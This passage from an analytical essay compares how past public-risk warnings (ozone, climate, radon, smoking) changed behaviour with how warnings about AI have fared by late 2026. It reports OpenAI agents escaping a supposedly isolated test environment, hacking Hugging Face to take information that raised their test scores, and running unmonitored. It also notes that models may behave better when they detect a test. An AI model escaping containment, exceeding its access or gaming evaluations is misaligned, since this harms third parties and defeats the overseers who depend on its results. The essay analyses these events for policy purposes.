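Countries face the same choice as the residents, except that a large country may suffer enough of the harm it causes to make acting alone worthwhile. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses this to explain why the United States led the effort to protect the ozone layer but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement under which rich countries were to limit their greenhouse gases. The table gives the costs and benefits to the United States as prominent analysts saw them at the time:

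| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Same cuts in CFCs by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Same cuts in greenhouse gases by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

*Billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.*

The Environmental Protection Agency, which produced the Montreal figures, projected that ozone loss would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Each dollar spent on the treaty would bring the United States about $170 of benefits, compared with $65 if it acted alone, so it had good reason to act alone and a stronger reason to bring other countries in. American cuts alone would have reduced the expected ozone loss in 2050 from 15.7 to 10.4 per cent. But because other countries' use of CFCs was growing, the loss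 by 2100 would still have been 49 per cent instead of 50, compared with 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would bring about four cents of benefit for each dollar spent. They expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The agreement covered too few countries, since it set no limits on emissions from China, India and other developing countries.

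American politicians' responses were broadly consistent with these figures. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action on ozone, and a favourable study by his economic advisers helped to settle a dispute within the administration. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries. Sunstein assumes only that senators had a rough idea of who would pay and who would gain, not that they had studied the estimates.

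The Kyoto estimates were very uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of the American cost ranged from $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide to $852 billion if they could not trade at all. Other economists expected much more damage from climate change, which would make cutting emissions more valuable. Opponents of the treaty may have quoted high costs to justify a position they already held.

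Montreal also allowed trade sanctions against countries that broke the rules, while Kyoto had no comparable penalty. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how many more measures it would require. This partly explains why the costs were higher, so it need not contradict Sunstein. But it also gave far more industries a reason to lobby against controls, and two treaties are too few to separate these explanations.

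More than 130 countries ratified Kyoto, but many had promised very little, so ratification is weak evidence that governments will make sacrifices for the rest of the world. Russia agreed to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level when they were already 30 per cent below it. Of the 15 European Union countries that Sunstein lists, only three were meeting their targets in 2003, though the others still had several years to comply. California is harder to explain with the model because it adopted limits roughly like Kyoto's in 2006, even though no single state can noticeably slow global warming.

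### Messages about climate change

Experiments on individuals allow a more direct test. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective intervention for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and support for policies such as carbon taxes by 2.6 points. Willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media, which takes almost no effort, rose by up to 12.1 per cent.

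Participants could also have real trees planted by working through up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task. No message increased the number of pages they completed, and four reduced it. Those four messages also took the longest to get through, so people may have run out of time or patience. After adjusting for this in an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that five of the other messages seemed to help.

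The messages increased an act that took almost no effort but not a laborious one, which fits the model. The model also implies that support for policies should be easier to change than demanding behaviour, and it was, but only slightly. However, the participants earned 333,333 trees between them, more than five each, so many were evidently willing to do some voluntary work for a benefit they would hardly share, even though the messages did not make them do more of it.

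Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults. People's intentions to act rose most when they imagined themselves suffering in a future damaged by climate change. Imagining a fictional character in that position had a smaller effect. This supports the idea that people respond more to harm to themselves, but writing a letter to a child they were close to worked nearly as well. Learning how to shrink their carbon footprint made participants think such changes would do more good, but did not make them more inclined to make those changes. The study measured only intentions, which are easy to state.

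Some campaigners describe climate change as a threat to health, hoping to make it feel personal. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of such messages, identified six studies that measured whether the messages made people intend to live more sustainably. None found a significant effect. One explanation, based on the model, is that taking the bus does almost nothing to protect a commuter's own health from climate change, even if they know about the danger.

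Appeals to take part in politics may be more promising. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments recorded civic and political actions on climate at a 34 per cent higher rate than the control group. Many of these actions were small, such as reading about solutions or talking to a friend. People who received the arguments recorded actions on only slightly more days than the control group, 18 out of 56 compared with 16.

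### Radon

People do not always act on warnings, even when they are the ones at risk. Radon, a radioactive gas that rises from the ground and collects indoors, causes lung cancer. *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests* (Timmons and Lunn, 2023) reports that radon kills more than 80,000 people a year worldwide, mostly through exposure at home. Testing for it is simple, but surveys in the United States, Canada and Europe suggest that only 7 to 10 per cent of households have done so.

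In Washington State, 76.5 per cent of people surveyed in 1993 had heard of radon, according to *Using the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) for Exposure Tracking*. Of those, a quarter knew how to test for it and fewer than 9 per cent had done so.

Timmons and Lunn worked with Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency to offer free tests to 3,500 homes in areas where radon, a gas that can cause cancer, was a particular problem. Of the households sent the agency's usual letter, 22 per cent accepted. A shorter letter raised this to 33 per cent. It said that the agency had reserved a test for them, that one in five homes had high levels, and that they had to reply by a certain date. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered. Adding a map of local radon levels seems to have reduced the response to 26 per cent, even though it gave people more information about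 their own risk. Even with the best letter, two-thirds of households did not take the free test.

Timmons and Lunn describe an earlier American trial, from 1991, in which more facts did not help either. People who learned that their own area had high radon levels ordered no more tests than people who got general advice. Technical knowledge does not seem to make people test sooner. *The efficacy of public health information for encouraging radon gas awareness* surveyed 2,390 people who were interested in testing. Only 20 per cent had tested after coming across the information once, and those who delayed longest were more likely to work in fields such as engineering and physical science.

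Radon has no smell and causes no symptoms for years, and people expect to be safe at home. They may therefore estimate their own expected loss as close to zero, whatever it really is. A test also protects a household only if it then fixes the problem. In *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model*, a study of volunteers who tested their homes, 47.5 per cent of those who had high readings and answered follow-up surveys had acted to lower them. If that rate applied in the Irish areas, where about one home in five has high levels, only about one test in ten would lead to a repair. The benefit of testing is therefore smaller than the danger of radon suggests, but filling in a form for a free test takes only a few minutes.

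Warnings about radon and seat belts show that a risk to oneself is not enough to make a warning work. The parents who changed how their babies slept were also responding to a small, invisible risk, but they were protecting someone else.

### Protecting patients and strangers

Hospital staff who don't wash their hands endanger both themselves and their patients. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested which danger was better to mention. They placed randomly assigned signs above 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. Some signs stated that hand hygiene "prevents you from catching diseases", others replaced "you" with "patients", and a third group had only a short slogan.

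Over two weeks, the share of soap or gel used from the dispensers with the patient sign rose from 37 to 54 per cent, while it hardly changed at the others. Some staff might just have switched dispensers, so Grant and Hofmann ran a second experiment in which nurses secretly watched their colleagues. In the units with the patient sign, staff cleaned their hands on 89 per cent of the occasions when they should have, up from 81 per cent. In the units with the personal sign, the figure stayed at 80 per cent.

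Each sign was in only four units in the second experiment, so an unrelated change in one or two units could have affected the result. Both experiments ended only two weeks after the signs went up, and staff may later have stopped noticing them. But the two methods gave consistent results, and neither relied on what people said about themselves.

Grant and Hofmann think that staff overestimate their own immunity, because they often skip washing and rarely fall ill as a result. They have no such illusion about patients. The model can allow for this if people give some weight $a$ to other people's losses:

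$$\Delta S + a\,\Delta O > C$$

$\Delta S$ is the reduction in a person's own expected loss, as that person sees it, and $\Delta O$ is the reduction in everyone else's. For a nurse who feels immune, $\Delta S$ is close to zero, but handwashing takes only seconds and $\Delta O$ includes a lower risk of serious infection for the patient in the next bed.

By the same formula, the resident who burns rubbish would stop if $a$ were just over 0.1, meaning that $10 of harm to other people mattered about as much as $1 of harm to oneself. Plenty of people probably care that much about a neighbour. They may still ignore a harm of a tenth of a cent to each of a million people, because no single person is noticeably better off when they stop. If so, collective hazards are difficult partly because there are so many victims and the harm to each is so small, not simply because the victims are other people.

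COVID-19 allowed a similar comparison, since avoiding infection also protects other people. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don't get it or don't spread it*, showed Americans messages about the threat to themselves, to their community or to both. In mid-March 2020, people who read about the threat to their community scored 82.5 out of 100 for their intention to take precautions, and those who read about the threat to themselves scored 79.9. By late April the three kinds of message worked equally well. *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention* also found no difference in Japan.

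Messages about other people may be most useful for those who feel safe. *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior* found that, among people who had little fear of the virus, these messages worked better than messages about oneself. But most people seem to have had both motives. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* cites a survey in North America and Europe in which over 80 per cent said they kept their distance to protect themselves and to protect others.

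These studies mostly measured intentions, but Jordan and colleagues also ran a field experiment that invited 152,556 newsletter subscribers to sign up for a contact-tracing app. The message that mentioned benefits both to oneself and to others seemed to do best, but the researchers had not properly randomized the messages. Overall, the COVID-19 results show that appeals to protect others can work as well as appeals to self-interest, but not that they generally work better.

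### Second-hand smoke and the case for a law

Evidence of harm to others can also justify a law that evidence of personal harm might not. It is much harder to claim a right to take a risk, as opponents of seat-belt laws did, when the risk falls on someone else. After the Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that tobacco smoke caused disease in bystanders, smoking in a bar or an office could no longer be considered a purely private choice.

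Asking smokers to be considerate would have done little for the people most exposed to their smoke. Suppose 200 customers smoke in a bar during an evening, and each adds an equal share of the smoke the bartender breathes. One customer who goes outside to smoke reduces the bartender's exposure by 0.5 per cent. The air would be clean only if all 200 went outside, and that would take a rule that applied to all of them.

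The evidence on secondhand smoke also gave more people a selfish reason to support smoke-free laws. Nonsmokers were a majority of American adults even in 1965. These laws required them to give up nothing, and once they believed that other people's smoke could make them ill, they could support the laws to protect their own health. Campaigners could now reduce the harm without first persuading smokers to quit.

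The 1986 report added to existing demand for smoke-free laws. Governments can also pass laws against risks that harm only the person taking them, as compulsory seat belts for adults show.

To change a private choice, information therefore has to convince people that the danger applies to them or to someone they care about, and that they can easily do something about it. Building support for a shared rule requires convincing enough voters and officials that the total harm exceeds the total cost, and that other people will have to comply as well.

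Changes in behaviour and changes in support for a policy also add up differently. If a warning persuades three in every 100 residents to stop burning their rubbish, the city has 3 per cent less smoke. If it instead persuades three in every 100 to favour a ban, the smoke may not change. But if support was at 49 per cent, the added support could pass the ban and stop nearly all the burning.

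## What warnings about AI have changed so far

Warnings about artificial intelligence have so far changed opinion far more than behaviour. By late 2026 most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, yet more than a billion people worldwide were using AI. Companies had responded mainly with promises, and governments had passed a few laws, most too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

The warnings concern at least three dangers. The first is harm to users, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages towards suicide. The second is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to harm others, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting in ways they do not want. Much of the public's anger about AI has been over other issues, such as jobs and electricity bills, so it is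 easy to credit a warning with a response that it did little to cause.

### Public opinion

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans almost every year how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
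| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

*Per cent of US adults.*

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two famous warnings followed in the spring, an open letter calling for a pause in development and a short statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because Americans encountered ChatGPT and the warnings within a few months of each other, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed to the rise. The share of concerned people then stayed the same through three more years of warnings.

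The latest Pew survey, in June 2026, came before the most widely read warning. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic over what *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) describes as irresponsible development. By the next evening more than 70 million people had seen his post, according to PBS News Hour (2026), though that figure may count some people more than once. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

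Opinion did seem to move after that. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a survey from 18 to 21 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that later that month 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, hardly different from 55 per cent in March. A warning about losing control of AI gives people little reason to change their minds about a chatbot that helps with their homework.

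Some of the concern may have been a response to news other than Coxon's post that month. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) mentions a recent incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Even then, 52 per cent of the people Quinnipiac surveyed worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents.

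Surveys agree fairly well on what people want done about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans would prefer slowing development to stopping it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with differently worded questions and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

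### Use and votes

Concern has not stopped people from using AI. The Next Web (2026) quotes Pew's researchers as finding that Americans use chatbots more and more while remaining highly sceptical of them. Use might have grown even faster without the warnings, but there is no comparison population to show this. Continued use does not prove that the concern is insincere. Like the resident who burns rubbish but would vote for a ban, someone who fears loss of control over AI would give up something useful by abstaining and make almost no difference to the danger.

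Believing the most extreme warning about AI, that it is likely to drive humanity extinct, seems to have had almost no effect on what voters wanted from politicians, at least before September. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent thought extinction likely without naming AI, about 2 per cent did both. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely and about 5 per cent of everyone else, a gap that rounding could easily explain.

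In the November midterm elections, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also quotes the pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 per cent. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

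These findings differ partly because Buchanan's question apparently made voters choose among issues, whereas the exit polls let them call several issues major. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more people cited corruption and the cost of living. They think it is unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress.

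Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats when it was published had records that Newsweek rated as favourable to AI. Looking only at the losers repeats the mistake that Geddes found in studies of economic growth. If most of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, supporting AI may not have hurt the losers.

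The data-centre votes had an effect, but warnings about dangerous AI probably played a small part in them. In May, seven in ten Americans already opposed having a data centre in their own community. Mills reports that they worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and that people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw the buildings. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In July, New York's governor had ordered a one-year halt to new data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. A halt like this may slow AI development, but it doesn't make any AI system safer.

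### Which warnings people respond to

Some researchers feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Those headlines increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. The experiments measured opinion just after people read the headlines, so they are weak evidence of how people behaved later.

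Campaigners have also asked what would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57 per cent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, and 69 per cent of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

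Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, which includes human extinction, did worst overall. The researchers think this is because people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to relate an unprecedented danger to their own lives.

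This method only ranks messages against one another, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people. Participants in the test also didn't have to sign a petition or contact a politician. In focus groups, people seldom connected the threat to their jobs with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they openly argue for a change of strategy.

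A randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the Social Change Lab gives their conclusion some independent support. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The high score for environmental harms fits later American votes on data centres.

Internet search data also support the argument. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, few people searched for "AI regulation" after the warnings of 2023, and searches rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Coxon's resignation is a partial counterexample. It drew enormous attention to the kind of warning that had performed worst in tests less than a year earlier, perhaps because it came from an insider and followed a real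 incident. It's less clear whether the attention lasted.

### What companies promised and what they did

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies in 2023 and 2024. The policies set out which dangerous abilities the companies would test for and which safeguards they would need if a model had them. Anthropic's original policy went furthest, because the company promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models.

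In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone bears all the losses while its competitors carry on. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in selling models. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited the decision, according to The Next Web. The commitments had lasted less than three years, and Anthropic dropped them before anyone outside the company could enforce them. BetaKit reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government that summer to pace development, which would bind their employers' competitors as well.

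Publishing test results is a concrete step. In July 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark 1.1 model with a report on tests for chemical and biological dangers, hacking and loss of control. In *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Hashim was surprised by the report because Meta was not known for good safety practices. Hashim thought SpaceXAI's release of Grok 4.5 at about the same time "may have broken the law". Meta's report may therefore owe as much to legal duties as to warnings. It shows that Meta ran the tests, but not whether Meta changed the model in response.

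When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

Unusually, someone measured what would have happened without the precaution. Hacking ability rose by 48 points between the two models and would otherwise have risen by 57.5, so the precaution removed about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot did change its conduct, but the effect on the danger was small. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in November, so anyone with enough computing power can now train the missing skills back in. Moonshot also had its own reasons to appear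 careful, since American politicians already regarded Chinese models with suspicion.

### Repairing flaws that AI finds

Organisations act much faster when a warning identifies a fault in their own software. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

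Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites had installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass attacks on real sites.

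As with the Year 2000 fault, that quiet could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared. The decoys are some evidence that the repairs worked, because they show that attackers were trying and could compromise an unrepaired server.

This is the quickest response to any AI-related warning so far, but the warning was about two flaws in ordinary software, and AI was only the tool used to find them. Website owners would have wanted the repair however the flaws were found. AI made the repair more urgent, because the same tools could help an attacker find and use a flaw within days. No comparable repair exists for loss of control, because nobody can identify the lines of code that would cause it.

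### Laws and voluntary agreements

Governments have used both laws and promises:

| Measure | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's disclosure law | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's disclosure law | Law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | First deadlines at the end of December 2026 and January 2027 |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | Law | In force since August 2026 |
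| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Law | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Law | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

California's law has the clearest link to expert warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepted that powerful AI could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm, and noted that experts disagreed about how likely this was. It recommended making companies publish more about their safety practices, protecting employees who report dangers, and collecting reports of harmful incidents.

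Newsom signed a law along these lines three months later. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, report on the risks of new models and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's law is similar. Neither law sets a standard for how safe a model has to be, and the leading companies were already publishing much of what the laws require. The laws probably matter more for companies that had published little or might otherwise stop publishing.

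The White House Accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation. Six companies signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. If they keep to this, outsiders will be able to check some of the companies' claims about themselves.

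The timing suggests that the September warnings helped, but an election was also five weeks away, and only 31 per cent of adults in Labow's poll approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary agreement would prevent a stricter law. At the event Mills describes, Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, said that some AI leaders want rules as long as the rules don't do too much.

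Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Democratic majorities to pass a stricter AI law early in 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign the bill. If he does, the warnings will have influenced policy through an election that most people decided on other grounds.

The European Commission already has stronger powers. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU fixed the starting date for these powers in 2024, before the warnings of 2026, but those warnings might contribute to the powers' first use. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that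 agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers doubt that the law covers such tests, because it exempts research.

### One European amendment, two outcomes

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, along with AI-generated sexual images of children. It also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for some and a year for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and the duties include checking training data for bias and having a person oversee the system.

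The same legislators tightened one rule and loosened another in a single text, so a general mood for or against regulation cannot explain both changes. A lack of warnings cannot explain the difference either, because researchers had warned for years about biased hiring and lending software.

The ban followed a scandal early in the year, when users of X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Anyone could see what the product did and whom it harmed. Few respectable companies would lose money, and sexual images of children were already illegal, so the ban was a small step. By contrast, people rarely learn that a biased program rejected them for a job, and the cost of preventing this falls on thousands of companies, which have good reason to ask for more time.

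Late technical standards and industry lobbying probably both contributed to the delay. Companies needed the standards in order to comply, and the Commission gave their lateness as a reason for postponing the duties. A ban on an app needs no such standards. But the missing standards would not by themselves explain why industry groups had pressed for lighter rules as well as a delay, and legislators could have set interim requirements.

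The nudification ban addresses misuse, and most of the postponed duties would protect people from decisions others make about them. Neither does much about loss of control over AI. By 5 December the ban had been in force for only three days, too short to show whether it had reduced the number of fake images or moved the apps outside the EU.

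## Which of the conditions AI risk shares

Warnings about harm to chatbot users have much in common with past warnings that changed behaviour. Warnings about misuse have less in common with them, and warnings about loss of control have the least. The table below compares the three dangers at the end of 2026. The user has to act in the first column and the developer in the other two, because a warning will not stop a criminal.

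| Condition | Harm to a user | Misuse by others | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitute | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Harm to the actor | Yes | No | Partly |
| Clear instruction | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
| Supportive norm | Weak | Yes | Weak |
| Price | No | No | No |
| Enforced law | Partly | Partly | Barely |
| Few producers able to change the product | Yes | Partly | Yes, for now |
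| Deadline or visible event | Events | Events | Near misses |

Some of the conditions are easier to assess than others. Many chatbots are free, so price discourages almost nobody. People already condemn hacking and terrorism, but few would disapprove of a friend for using a chatbot. Advice to parents to keep children away from companion apps is as specific as advice to lay babies on their backs, though harder to follow.

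### Safer products and false reassurance

For most users, a chatbot that responds carefully to talk of suicide is as useful as one that doesn't, so a safer substitute seems possible with few drawbacks. The exception is people who like a chatbot because it agrees with everything they say. *Will there be warning shots?* reports that this tendency, called sycophancy, was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis and suicide. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

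Misuse is harder to prevent by design, because the same abilities have good and bad uses. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the example of models that can help scientists discover drugs and could also help someone create a new pathogen.

AI agents that could escape human control have no good substitute. Companies pay for agents because they can carry out long tasks unsupervised, and the same ability makes them dangerous. A program that only reads X-rays is unlikely to escape anyone's control, but it can't do those tasks.

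Safety measures could also resemble cigarette filters, which eased concern without removing the hazard. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the company had put the models in a "highly isolated environment" that still let them download approved software through an internal service. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach other OpenAI systems and then the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have files relevant to the test, hacked it and took information that raised their scores.

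Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that the download service meant the environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often disconnect such systems from the internet. Developers could do the same today, at least for dangerous tests, so some of the advice on loss of control is specific enough to act on.

Within three days of OpenAI's admission, members of Congress from both parties had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that the act would require leading companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. But the power to shut down a model helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The agents had worked over a weekend, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not, by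 default, monitor models during evaluation.

Tests can also mislead people. Low-tar cigarettes did well in machine tests, but smokers compensated by smoking more of them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a model might behave better in a test than in use. A good result would then reassure people more than it should.

### Holding back alone

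Someone who stops confiding in a chatbot is no longer exposed to the harm that confiding can cause. But stopping does almost nothing to reduce the risk of AI misuse or loss of control, because more than a billion other people keep using chatbots.

A developer's restraint matters much more, because there are so few developers. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of disastrously losing control of a system, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

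$$1-(1-0.02)^5 \approx 0.096$$

If one of the five developers stops, the chance falls from 9.6 to 7.8 per cent. But if the other four rush to win its customers, and the haste raises each one's own chance to 2.5 per cent, the total returns to 9.6 per cent. The developer that stopped has then lost its business without lowering the overall risk.

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that the argument against one developer pausing alone is sound only if its rivals would respond by taking considerably more risk. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Nobody has measured whether rivals would respond that way. A rule that slowed all five developers would avoid the problem.

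Countries face the same difficulty. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning that countries with looser rules might gain an advantage in AI, which would push others to loosen theirs. It argues that deregulation does not bring the promised national security and that countries need to cooperate. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that US senators disagreed at a September hearing over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

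### A few developers and chip makers

The best reason to compare AI with CFCs, which governments could control at a few factories, is that only a few companies train the most powerful AI models. These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest details on them.

The comparison fails once a developer publishes a model. Every new can of hairspray needed more gas from a factory, whereas anyone can copy a trained model at almost no cost. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and complex infrastructure. Controlling a few producers could limit what the next models can do, but it cannot remove a model already on thousands of computers. The table therefore rates this condition lower for misuse, because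 an older model may be dangerous enough.

The companies' interests also differ. DuPont made many other chemicals and expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to rely on, and no safer product that would replace the income from their most capable models. They might still accept limits that applied equally to their competitors.

### Decades, years and months

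Smoking in the United States took forty years to halve after the Surgeon General's report. New cars had seat belts from 1968, but in 1987 only 42 per cent of people wore them. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs.

AI changes substantially within a year. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that most experts thought AI models could not carry out programming or research projects lasting several days on their own. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's models spent a weekend breaking into another company, taking thousands of actions.

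A rule written for one year's AI models may not suit the next year's. Late rules on cigarettes and CFCs still fitted the hazard, because a cigarette was about as dangerous in 2004 as in 1964 and CFC molecules did not change while diplomats negotiated. The EU's delay of up to 16 months for its high-risk AI duties would have mattered little for seat belts, but it is longer than the time between those experts' judgement and the Hugging Face breach.

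Some warnings changed behaviour quickly. Most parents who laid babies on their stomachs stopped within four years, and gay men in New York changed their behaviour about as quickly. In both cases people could protect themselves or their children without waiting for a law. Warnings about harm to chatbot users could work as quickly. Preventing loss of control of AI requires agreement among companies and probably governments, which has usually taken much longer.

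Loss of control also has no deadline, whereas companies repairing the Year 2000 fault could count backwards from a known date. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts expected the most severe AI risks to be decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. No such harm is known to have occurred in the 18 months since, which gives people a reason to discount the next urgent forecast, even if the earlier one was wrong only about timing.

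### California's lessons from tobacco and oil

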